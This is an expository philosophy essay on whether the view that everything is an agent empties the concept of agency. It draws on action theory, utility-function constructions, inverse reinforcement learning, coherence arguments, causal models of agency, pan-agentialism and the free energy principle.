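# The view that everything is an agent, and whether it leaves the concept of agency any content

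## What it means to say that everything is an agent

An agent is something that acts. In the loosest sense, any system is an agent if someone can describe its behaviour as choosing actions to pursue a goal. A few writers in philosophy, biology and AI research accept that agents are then more or less everywhere, including animals, companies, rocks and perhaps any arbitrary collection of objects. Others reply that if everything is an agent, we learn little about a thing by calling it one. Five cases illustrate the dispute.

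- A stone falls off a cliff. Hardly anybody today would call it an agent. People did once say that stones wanted to reach the ground, and according to the essay *Subjectivity vs Agency*, science gained enormous predictive power by swapping such wants for mechanisms.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room drops below 20 degrees and off again when the room is warm. Opinion splits. Some approaches in AI do count thermostats as agents, a usage that *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets aside as "broad and metaphorical".
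- A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. It seems to be up to something, though it has no brain to be up to it with.
- A firm drops one product and launches another. People say without blinking that a company is pursuing a new strategy. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat such talk as an approximation that can still help with prediction.
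- Take that same stone, that same thermostat and a stranger in Lima who has never heard of either, and treat the three as one object. The stranger is an agent. Is the trio? The question sounds silly, but the most general form of the view answers yes.

### The ordinary concept and the technical one

Philosophers use "agency" in a very broad sense and a narrow one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in the very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", because things that enter into causal relations act on one another. The stone, for example, acts on the ground when it lands. All five cases count as agency in this sense, but it has nothing to do with goals and amounts to causation.

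Philosophers usually use "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally. The standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson around 1960, counts an event as an action if it is intentional under some description. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, that single event is your action because it is intentional under the description "turning on the light", even though it is unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". The standard theory adds that the right beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson describes a climber who intends to rid himself of the man on his rope by letting go, but the intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but not in the right way, so the loosening was something that happened to him rather than an action. Ferrero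 (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, treats this distinction between doings and mere happenings as basic, because how people classify a thing affects how they interact with it, explain it and appraise it.

On the narrow reading, the stranger in Lima is an agent, and the stone and the thermostat are not. Whether the firm is an agent depends on whether it makes sense to attribute beliefs and intentions to a group. The bacterium is not an agent, at least if it has no mental representations, and some philosophers take that as a sign that the standard theory is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" in 2009 for organisms of this kind. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm, where the basic goal is to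 go on existing. The bacterium meets this definition, but the thermostat does not, because it has no metabolism to maintain, and presumably neither does the trio, because it is not unified.

Many researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, come to the field because they worry about powerful AI, and they want a definition of agency they can calculate with. One of them, Alex Altair, writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that researchers hope for a mathematical formulation of what it means to be an agent, comparable to what Newton's *Principia* provided for moving bodies. He provisionally pictures an agent as an entity that does something like maximising a utility function and has something like a model of the world and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. Some people in the field ask what an ideal agent should do, some ask how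 to design agents that are safe or limited, and some ask which systems count as agents at all, which is the question the universal view bears on. Altair tests his ideas on awkward examples, such as a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, and the entire universe. He would also like to be able to determine whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent, which assumes that the answer could be yes or no.

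It is an open question what a system must have to count as an agent. A wiki page, *Comparison of terms related to agency*, lists well over a dozen things one might check, including whether the system searches through possible answers, whether it has an explicit model of the world, how well it keeps working when its surroundings change, and whether one can model it as having a utility function. The argument that everything is an agent relies only on the last of these.

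Not everyone in the field expects a single definition of agency. In *We are confused about agency*, an agent foundations researcher compares agency to life, which takes many forms and works through many mechanisms but follows a few shared principles. The researcher gives a probability of about 65% that "confused" is the wrong word for the present state of knowledge. A commenter replied that the dominant framework, expected utility maximisation, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found.

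### Six terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation a system can meet. The thermostat's policy is "heat below 20 degrees, otherwise don't". A *utility function* gives a number to each outcome, or to each whole history, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. A utility function for the thermostat might give 1 to every hour the room spends near 20 degrees and 0 to every other hour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds a theory on the contrast between these two kinds of description. It calls a system a "device" when the system is described as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when it is described by a function that it optimises.

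Outcomes are often uncertain. The *expected utility* of an action $a$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* gives the example of a robot taxi that scores routes on time, cost and comfort. Suppose the motorway is worth 10 if clear and −20 if jammed, with a one-in-ten chance of a jam, while the back streets are worth 6 for certain. The motorway's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so a taxi that maximises expected utility takes the motorway.

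An *aggregate* is any collection of things treated as a single object, even if they have no connection to one another, as with the stone, the thermostat and the stranger. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its *content* is what follows about a thing when the concept applies to it. The extension of "mammal" includes whales and bats. The content of "mammal" includes the fact that the females produce milk, so someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can infer how it feeds its young.

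### Three claims

"Everything is an agent" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- The degree claim: everything has some degree of agency, even if a stone has very little.
- The description claim: one can describe anything as an agent.
- The aggregate claim: any aggregate whatever is an agent.

The degree claim suits people who think it is a waste of time to look for a sharp line between agents and everything else. Roman Leventov takes this attitude, which he draws from the biologist Michael Levin, in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*. He applies "agent" to virtually anything one can think of, but he finds neural networks and graphics chips more "interesting" agents than rocks, and he thinks the interesting questions are how much agency a system has and of what sort. However, having some degree of a property does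 not always amount to having the property outright. Every building has some height, for example, but most are not tall. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture, a distinction that the degree claim tends to blur. On their usage, someone could find traces of the process in a thing without showing that it is an agent.

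The description claim is about what people can do with a model. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) argues for studying agency as a choice of modelling strategy rather than looking for properties that agents have in themselves. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is even more cautious. It defines what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, but leaves open whether a true agent needs something more. It also accepts that the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in several ways. Neither paper claims that every object should be treated as an agent, but both show how someone could accept the description claim and still deny that thermostats are really agents.

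Few people defend the aggregate claim in full, though Leventov comes close. On one definition he adopts, an agent is any collection of variables that interacts with the rest of the universe only through a further set of variables, called a Markov blanket. The members of the collection need not be physically close together, and he counts copies of one neural network running on separate chips as a single agent. But his definition still requires a particular kind of boundary, and it is not obvious that the stone, the thermostat and the stranger share one.

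The aggregate claim is the strongest of the three because it entails the other two. A stone is a collection of mineral grains, so if every aggregate is an agent, the stone is one. It then has at least some agency, and anyone who describes it as an agent describes it correctly. The same holds for things with no parts, provided an aggregate may have just one member. The degree claim also weakly entails the description claim, since if the stone has a trace of agency, "a very slight agent" is a true description of it.

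None of these entailments holds in reverse. We can describe a stormy sky as angry, and even predict rain from that description, without the sky having a temper. The description claim implies the degree claim only with the further premise that fitting the description is all there is to having the property. Similarly, the members of a collection can each have agency without the collection being an agent. The stone, the thermostat and the stranger each have a temperature, but the trio has no single temperature. Someone may reply that "everything" already includes the trio, so it too has some degree of agency. Even then, the trio need not be an agent, just as a building with some height need not be tall.

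The *universal view* is the position that everything, including any collection of things, is an agent or may be treated as one. Saying that everything is an agent commits a person to the aggregate claim, whereas saying that everything may be treated as one only extends the description claim to aggregates.

### Why people call the view panpsychist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* gives the current definition of panpsychism as the view that mentality is fundamental and ubiquitous in the natural world. By "mentality" today's defenders nearly always mean experience, and an electron might have an extremely basic form of it. Replacing experience with agency gives what looks a lot like the view that everything is an agent. *The ABC of Agency, Being up for grabs and Contingency* (2016) uses "panpsychism" in this sense when it suggests that agency might exist only in humans,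 only in living things, or everywhere, "in a panpsychism akin to process philosophy". Process philosophy takes events and processes to be more basic than things.

Agency and mind have long been linked. Thales, in the sixth century BCE, held that beings with minds move themselves, and he concluded that magnets have minds because they move themselves. He was inferring mind from something like agency. Schopenhauer thought that will is what people know best in themselves, and he took it to be the inner nature of everything.

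They are still separate claims, with different implications for the stone. A panpsychist need only say that the stone's fundamental parts have mental properties, not that the stone itself has a mind, and panpsychists since Leibniz have had ways of distinguishing true unities from mere aggregates. The aggregate claim makes no exception for mere aggregates, so it counts the stone itself as an agent.

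One can also hold either view without the other. We can imagine an electron that has some slight experience but pursues nothing. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, Goff argues separately that it is coherent, and consistent with observation, to suppose that the smallest things exercise a free causal power of their own. He would hardly need that argument if experience entailed agency. Conversely, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines "functional agency" by what a system does and leaves experience out of the definition. The first condition is that the system can generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, which a thermostat could plausibly do without experiencing anything. Leventov accepts both views, since he treats consciousness, like agency, as a matter of degree.

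### The argument and the objection

The argument for the universal view is short.

1. Any behaviour fits some goal.
2. Fitting a goal is enough for being an agent.
3. Any collection of things has behaviour.
4. So any collection of things is an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues define "fits a goal" precisely. A component of a system is an agent relative to a utility function $U$ if, however the rest of the system is set, no other policy for that component has a higher expected $U$. If $U$ is constant, say 5 for every outcome, then every policy has an expected utility of 5, so every component counts as an agent relative to $U$, whatever it does.

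Most of the philosophical questions concern the step from saying that a system's behavior fits a goal to saying that the system is an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a similar step, using as its test whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation.) Fitting a goal is not enough to pass this test, because the system's states must also track beliefs in the right way. Realists about the mind reject the step because they hold that ascribing beliefs and desires is appropriate only if the right internal states exist. Daniel Dennett's position is somewhere between these two. He would have observers treat a system as rational when doing so predicts its behavior well, which is a harder condition to meet than fitting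 a goal to it.

The behaviour of a collection, such as the trio, over one minute is just a list of what its members do: the stone falls, the thermostat clicks and the stranger walks across the street. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* requires deciding what counts as a system before the test begins, for instance by drawing a boundary, but the argument for the universal view does not.

The objection is shorter still.

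1. A concept informs people only by excluding something.
2. On the universal view, the concept of an agent excludes nothing.
3. So on the universal view, nobody learns anything from hearing that a thing is an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues make the same complaint about their own constant utility function. Modelling a system as an agent that optimises this function yields no false predictions, but it yields no "non-vacuous predictions" either. This is a *trivial ascription*, meaning one that fits whatever the system does.

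The objection is compatible with the argument. An objector can grant that every collection of things is an agent and add that calling something an agent therefore gives no information about it. A defender who wants the word to keep some content has to find it in differences between agents, perhaps in which goal each one has or how much agency it has.

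## How any behaviour can be read as the pursuit of a goal

The argument for the view that everything is an agent starts from the premise that any behaviour fits some goal. This premise is a theorem that is easy to prove. The proof requires no knowledge of a system beyond its behaviour, because one can always write down a utility function that fits that behaviour. There are two standard ways to construct such a function.

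### Two proofs

A policy fits a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected utility. For any system, let $\pi^*$ be its actual policy and let $h$ be a history, meaning everything that happens to the system and everything it does.

One proof uses the constant function again. Give every history the utility $k$. The probabilities of the possible histories add up to 1, so for any policy $\pi$

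$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,k = k.$$

All policies tie, so none beats $\pi^*$.

That may feel like cheating, since a system that is indifferent between all histories hardly has a goal. The other proof uses a function with a definite preference. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the system does, at every step, what $\pi^*$ tells it to do, and let

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

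The expected utility of a policy is now the probability that it keeps the system inside $H$. The actual policy, $\pi^*$, is certain to do so, so it scores 1, the highest possible score. If $\pi^*$ is deterministic, any policy that would act differently in a situation with some chance of arising scores less. If $\pi^*$ is random, $H$ has to include every action it might take, so some other policies also score 1, but none scores higher. We can call this utility function the *rubber-stamp function*, because it gives the highest score to whatever the system was going to do anyway.

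Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used almost the same construction for a more hopeful purpose, to show that for any well-behaved AI system a user might want, some reward function would produce it. They let $H$ be the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended, and they rewarded the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to $H$. Provided $H$ is not empty, every optimal policy then stays in $H$ with probability 1. They called this example trivial and warned that a machine might not be able to learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data. However, the proof does not require the behaviour to be good, so it also gives a reward function for a stone if $H$ contains the histories in which the stone falls off a cliff.

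### The thermostat as a one-step choice

Suppose a thermostat reads either cold or warm, then acts once, either heating the room or staying off. In a well-insulated room, heating turns a cold room warm and a warm room hot, and staying off changes nothing. The thermostat has four possible policies.

| Policy | A cold room becomes | A warm room becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold, off when warm | warm | warm |
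| Always heat | warm | hot |
| Never heat | cold | warm |
| Off when cold, heat when warm | cold | hot |

Someone who has never seen a thermostat might consider all four policies equally likely. If she hears that it maximises a constant utility function, she learns nothing about which policy it follows, because all four are optimal.

If she hears instead that utility is 1 for a warm room at the next step and 0 for anything else, only the policy in the top row remains, since every other policy gives the wrong temperature for at least one reading. Narrowing four candidates to one gives her $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, which answer the two yes-or-no questions of whether the system heats a cold room and whether it heats a warm one.

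The rubber-stamp function for an ordinary thermostat also leaves only the top row, but she has to know the policy to write the function. There are four rubber-stamp functions, one for each policy, so picking out the right one takes 2 bits, the same amount of information the function then provides. If she hears only that the thermostat maximises some rubber-stamp function, she still has four candidates. She could learn the warm-room goal, however, without having seen the thermostat do anything, perhaps from the box it came in, and then work out both actions from what she knows about rooms.

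### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to work out goals from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) is about recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. (A reward function is roughly a utility function split into one value per step.) Ng and Russell wanted to use this to teach machines a skill by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Before giving any algorithm, they characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

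Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof. Suppose that reward depends only on the state a system is in. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total reward the system can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. Let $P_{sa}(s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, in every state, the action it picks leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

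$$\sum_{s'} P_{s\pi(s)}(s')\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

If the reward is zero in every state, $V^\pi$ is also zero, and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, which holds for every policy. Another lecture, IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has students find an "obvious reward vector" that satisfies its version of these inequalities, and the zero vector is a valid answer.

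Anyone who wants a useful answer therefore needs a further reason to prefer one reward function to another. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the first papers on the subject looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero function, under which all policies do equally well. Ng and Russell also added a penalty that favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a heavier penalty produces a simpler function. A heavy enough penalty brings back the zero function, which is the simplest of all. The Gradient calls these choices intuitive heuristics and mentions that other researchers have used different ones. The observed behaviour doesn't determine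 which heuristic to use.

### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* made the point widely known in AI safety. Coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Many people concluded that a very intelligent AI would look like an expected utility maximiser, and many of them also thought such maximisers were dangerous. Shah replied that any policy can be viewed as maximising expected utility. His utility function gives 1 at each step if the system takes the action its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise.

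His example is a robot that only twitches, such as a random number generator connected to a motor. The robot perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 for each twitch at the moment it happens. A robot with the goal of twitching as often as possible over its lifetime might guard its power supply, but there is no reason to expect that of this one, because its rubber-stamp function would also give 1 for lying still if the battery died.

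Shah's version has a small gap if something can stop the robot from earning points. Suppose its next twitch will snap a cable and end the scoring. The robot could then score more by holding still once and twitching for years afterwards, so its actual policy would not be optimal. Leike and colleagues avoid the gap by making each reward depend on the whole history so far, so that a single departure from $\pi^*$ loses every later reward.

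Shah also considers whether his result leaves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without content. The theorem states that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. He answers that his set-up has no gambles, and without them the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, that is, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Behaviour alone can't show that someone has broken that rule. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. He looks irrational because he is back where he started and three pence poorer. But if his preferences are over whole histories, he may prefer the history in which he makes these swaps to any other. To show that his preferences are intransitive, we have to assume that having tea at the end was the same to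 him as having tea at the start.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, says that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. It agrees with Shah that this does not make everything goal-directed, but adds that a thing's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea for you to model it as a maximiser. This test is much harder to pass, because the goal has to be worth using as well as fit the behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disagrees with Shah about AI, but says that others had observed before him that any behaviour can be read as maximising something.

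### Goals and incompetence

The systems discussed so far pursue their goals perfectly. Real systems often fail, so an observer has to work out both which goal a system pursues and how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann model this by splitting a policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the system's rationality, biases and mistakes. The pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the system for longer won't help to identify the right pair.

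Under this model, any goal fits any behaviour, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever reward function the planner is given. A thermostat can be modelled as wanting the room warm. It can also be modelled as wanting the room freezing, or as wanting something unrelated to temperature, if its planner responds to every goal by heating below 20 degrees. The universal view requires only that each behaviour fit at least one goal, so this construction more than meets the requirement.

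The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they give three pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces $\pi$;
- a reward of 1 for the action $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward;
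- the negative of that reward, with a planner that grabs the lowest.

The top pair is the constant function again, and the middle pair is the rubber stamp. The bottom pair describes a system that always takes the worst possible action for achieving its own goal.

All three pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and each of the three takes only a few lines of code to build from the policy. One can similarly reverse any sensible explanation by flipping the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The theory that Anna likes chocolate and is fairly good at getting it is about as simple as the theory that she hates chocolate and keeps getting it by mistake.

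One caveat is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the sensible explanation had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Another caveat is that they only conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the silly ones, partly because it would have to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about reversed goals still stands, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

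Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that a description of how things are doesn't imply how they ought to be without an extra premise.

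### Agents that respond to change

One could try to do better by asking how a system would behave if its surroundings worked differently. Jørgensen and colleagues build this question into their definition of an agent. In their causal models, the heater's state and the room's temperature are variables. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule that sets its value given the variables it directly depends on. The thermostat's policy is the mechanism for the heater's state. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms, including how the boiler responds to the switch and how fast the room loses heat.

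Write $S$ for the variable under test, $\tilde S$ for its mechanism, $\tilde c$ for a context, and $F_{\tilde S}(\tilde c)$ for the policy the mechanism actually adopts in that context. Then $\tilde S$ is an agent relative to a utility function $U$ if

$$F_{\tilde S}(\tilde c) \in \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s, \tilde c}\big[U(V)\big] \quad \text{for every context } \tilde c,$$

where $V$ stands for all the variables in the model and $\tilde s$ ranges over the policies available. An agent, in short, is a variable that responds rationally to a utility function. (One can substitute other standards of rationality, and the three researchers do not claim that the definition captures everything philosophers mean by agency.)

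For a specific goal, this is a demanding test. Suppose a plumber reconnects the pipes so that "heat" cools the room. A system rationally pursuing a warm room would reverse its policy. A shop-bought thermostat would keep its old one, so it isn't an agent relative to that goal if the model includes such a context. But the definition also allows a constant function as the goal, which lets every variable in the model qualify as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues connect this with the finding in inverse reinforcement learning that behaviour does not in general determine a reward function.

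They then define a *non-trivial agent*. It has to be an agent in the sense above, and its policy must differ between at least two contexts, $\tilde c$ and $\tilde c'$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tilde c,\,F_{\tilde S}(\tilde c)}(S \mid \mathrm{PA}_S) \;\neq\; \mathbb{P}_{\tilde c',\,F_{\tilde S}(\tilde c')}(S \mid \mathrm{PA}_S).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_S$ stands for the variables that $S$ directly depends on, such as the thermometer reading, so each side gives the probability of each action for each reading. The shop-bought thermostat doesn't meet the condition because its policy never changes. A tenant who works the switch by hand does meet it if they notice what the plumber has done. Jørgensen and colleagues use the condition in a result about when a group cannot be a non-trivial agent.

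However, the condition still allows constant utility functions. Suppose damp corrodes a thermostat's contacts, so that in a damp house it heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone. Its policy now differs between contexts, as the condition requires. Under a constant utility function all policies are equally good, so both of the thermostat's policies are best responses and it counts as a non-trivial agent. To exclude this case, one would also have to restrict which utility functions count.

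### Restricting the goals

One natural restriction is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as the temperature of the room at the next step, and to forbid ties. This still excludes no policy in the insulated room. Always heating suits a system that prefers hot to warm and warm to cold, and never heating suits one with the reverse preferences. Even the backwards policy, which leaves a cold room alone and heats a warm one, suits a system that prefers both cold and hot to warm.

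In a draughty room, the restriction rules out some policies. Suppose that heating always leaves the room warm at the next step and leaving the heating off always lets it go cold, whatever the reading was. The system then faces the same choice between warm and cold at both readings, so it will always heat if it prefers warm and never heat if it prefers cold. Only two of the four possible policies fit, so the claim that the system strictly prefers one outcome to the other carries 1 bit of information, even if nobody knows which outcome it prefers. With ten possible readings there are 1,024 policies and still only two that fit, so the claim carries 9 bits, and seeing what the system does at one reading is enough to predict what it will do at the other nine. The ordinary thermostat's policy is one of those ruled out, so the claim would be false of a thermostat in that room.

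Requiring simple functions has a similar effect. Keep the ten readings and suppose that one must be able to write down the goal in exactly four binary digits. There are only 16 such goals. If each picks out a single policy, at most 16 of the 1,024 policies can fit, which is worth at least 6 bits. Again one has to forbid ties, or at least constant functions, because the constant function is as simple as they come. (Using simplicity to decide whether a thing is an agent at all is a further step, which Orseau and colleagues take.)

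A defender of the universal view can fairly ask why anyone should accept these restrictions. One is that the function must depend only on outcomes. The function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of a thing's behaviour and 0 to any others already satisfies this, because it describes outcomes so finely that no two courses of action lead to the same one. The calculation for the draughty room works only because somebody decided to count all warm rooms as the same outcome, however their air molecules are arranged, and the thermostat's behaviour does not determine that decision.

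Besides, plenty of undoubted agents care about more than outcomes. A climber who wants to climb a mountain will turn down a helicopter ride to the summit. Someone may keep a promise to a dead friend even though breaking it would leave everyone just as well off. A rule that utility may depend only on outcomes would misdescribe both of them, and if its supporters relax it to include the climber, they need another reason to exclude the robot that values each of its twitches. As for simplicity, which 16 goals can be written in four digits depends on the code, and a code designed mainly for describing twitches might express the robot's goal in a single digit.

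The best answer to the defender, I'd say on the objector's behalf, is unavailable from behaviour alone.

One answer is that some things have been selected for their outcomes. A manufacturer designed the thermostat to keep rooms warm and would have scrapped a model that didn't. The bacterium descends from bacteria that reached the sugar. Nobody selected the stone for reaching the ground. A history of selection gives us reason to expect goals about temperature or food, described in about as much detail as the selection depended on, rather than goals about individual clicks or wriggles. But this answer relies on how a thing came to behave as it does, and the premise that any behaviour fits some goal concerns only the behaviour.

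## Theories that find agency throughout nature

Some philosophers and scientists have concluded that agency is widespread by asking what matter is like, what it takes for a thing to persist, or how best to get living tissue to do something. Their work supports the universal view better than a rubber-stamp function does, since anyone can write one for a stone after the fact without believing anything about stones. But they disagree about whether a stone is an agent, and most of their theories leave out the trio.

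### Particles that choose

Alfred North Whitehead, the philosopher and mathematician who founded modern process philosophy, thought that the world ultimately consists of brief events, which he called actual occasions. According to *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, each occasion selects and realises some possibilities from a continuum of them. Something a little like choosing therefore happens in every event, including those inside a stone. Whitehead did not conclude that the stone itself chooses. He took ordinary objects to be "societies" of occasions, and a society can hold together without any single event in which the whole of it decides what to do.

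Goff's version, which he calls pan-agentialism, is easier to examine because he spells out what each particle would have to do. He claims only that people who believe in a certain kind of free will have reason to take it very seriously, not that it is true or even plausible. On that account of free will, when Sarah raises her hand to ask a question, she herself causes the movement, rather than her beliefs and desires, and nothing causes her to cause it.

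Philosophers usually pair a causal power with a trigger. A fragile vase has the power to break, and a hard knock triggers that power. In Goff's view, a particle's power has no trigger. The particle uses it when, and only when, it chooses to, without knowing what it is bringing about. Its options appear to it only as a bare "do!" and the alternative of not doing.

If electrons were free, one would expect them to behave less predictably than they do. Goff answers with a principle he calls Desire Magnetism. If a subject can't think about reasons, has a strong inclination to do something and none against it, and is aware that it can do it, then it will inevitably do it. For example, a toddler who wants the cheese in front of her and has no contrary desire will go for the cheese. Goff holds that particles are always in this position. They are free, but "too stupid to do anything other than follow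 their inclinations".

If the action is inevitable, it is hard to see how it is free. Goff replies that an earlier event can make an action inevitable without compelling it. For example, a perfectly good and all-powerful God has the power to torture children but never would. Goff admits that this still seems contradictory, which he attributes to a habit of treating every necessity as compulsion. His reply may satisfy people who already believe in this kind of free will, but others will see little difference between a particle that could hold back but never would and one that can't.

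His positive argument is based on simplicity. People who believe in agent causation usually accept two kinds of causation: humans and perhaps some animals start things themselves, while everywhere else in nature events compel later events. If particles choose too, there is only one kind, and human choice develops from something simpler instead of appearing from nowhere.

Goff's view makes no difference to how a stone falls, but it does make a difference in the brain. Suppose Anushka, who thinks veganism is obligatory, is tempted by some cheese. On Goff's account, someone who knew the position of every particle in her body and all the laws of physics still couldn't predict whether she will eat it, because she, unlike her particles, can respond to reasons. He thinks nobody has shown that the brain's small parts determine everything the brain does, but he accepts that evidence of this would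 count against any libertarian free will. So the part of the theory that evidence could overturn is about people, and the theory extends agency from them to particles.

Pan-agentialism makes a stronger claim about the smallest things than the degree claim does, because it holds that each of them is an agent outright. It doesn't imply that the stone is an agent. Just as a panpsychist can deny that the stone has a mind, a pan-agentialist can treat the stone, and the more scattered trio, as collections of agents that aren't agents themselves.

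Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, come close to reversing this. They define an agent as a system that organises information about its surroundings into a model and uses the model in later interactions. An elementary particle has no parts with which to organise information, so it can't be an agent, but a system of four electrons might be. They then allow that even one electron could in principle count, if its position and spin served as its parts. They reject the thinner view, which they credit to the physicist Carlo Rovelli, that every interacting system is an agent. They also require a system's parts to interact with one another, which the stone, the thermostat and the stranger do not.

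### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a mathematical claim about things that keep a boundary between themselves and their surroundings over time. Roughly, the claim is that one can describe any such thing as inferring what is going on outside it and acting on what it infers.

Take the bacterium, and sort the variables in and around it into four groups. The external states, $\eta$, include how much sugar is nearby. The sensory states, $s$, are those of its receptors. The active states, $a$, are those of the tails it swims with. The internal states, $\mu$, are its inner chemistry. The receptors and tails together form a Markov blanket, $b = (s, a)$, if

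$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Once you know what the receptors and tails are doing, you can learn nothing more about the sugar from the inner chemistry, because any link between inside and outside goes through the blanket.

Now suppose the bacterium keeps its blanket for a long time. It must spend most of that time in a fairly narrow range of states, or it would fall apart. So each state of the blanket has a long-run probability $p(b)$, and the surprise of that state is $-\ln p(b)$, which is high for rare states and low for common ones. A system that lasts will tend to drift back from rare states to common ones. (It may also circulate among equally common states, as a planet does on its orbit.)

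The next step introduces beliefs. For each state of the blanket there is an average internal state, and there is also a spread of likely external states. Provided the same internal state never pairs with two different spreads, an observer can use the internal state as a label for the spread that goes with it. Call the labelled spread $q_\mu(\eta)$ and treat it as the bacterium's belief about the sugar. The free energy is then

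$$F = -\ln p(b) + D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big].$$

The last term measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities given the blanket. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

In an example with invented numbers that leaves out the tails, the receptors are on 90 per cent of the time, and when they are on, there is an 80 per cent chance that the surroundings are rich in sugar. The receptors have just come on, but the inner chemistry still encodes a belief of 50 per cent. The surprise is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, the error in the belief is about 0.22, and the free energy is their sum, about 0.33. As the chemistry updates to 80 per cent, the error vanishes and free energy falls to 0.11. An observer can call that perception. If the receptors go off, surprise rises to $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, and no change of belief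 can bring free energy below that. Only swimming somewhere else can lower it further, which an observer can call action. Friston calls the two together active inference. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, similarly says that an agent can reduce surprise either by changing its model of the world or by changing the world to fit the model.

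The bacterium doesn't have to calculate any of this. The belief is a label that an observer attaches to a correlation, and a stone has correlations too. Its surface separates its interior from the air, and its interior warms with the air on a hot afternoon. If the stone lasts, its interior can be described as tracking the weather. The free energy principle therefore supports the description claim, but only for things that have a Markov blanket and keep it.

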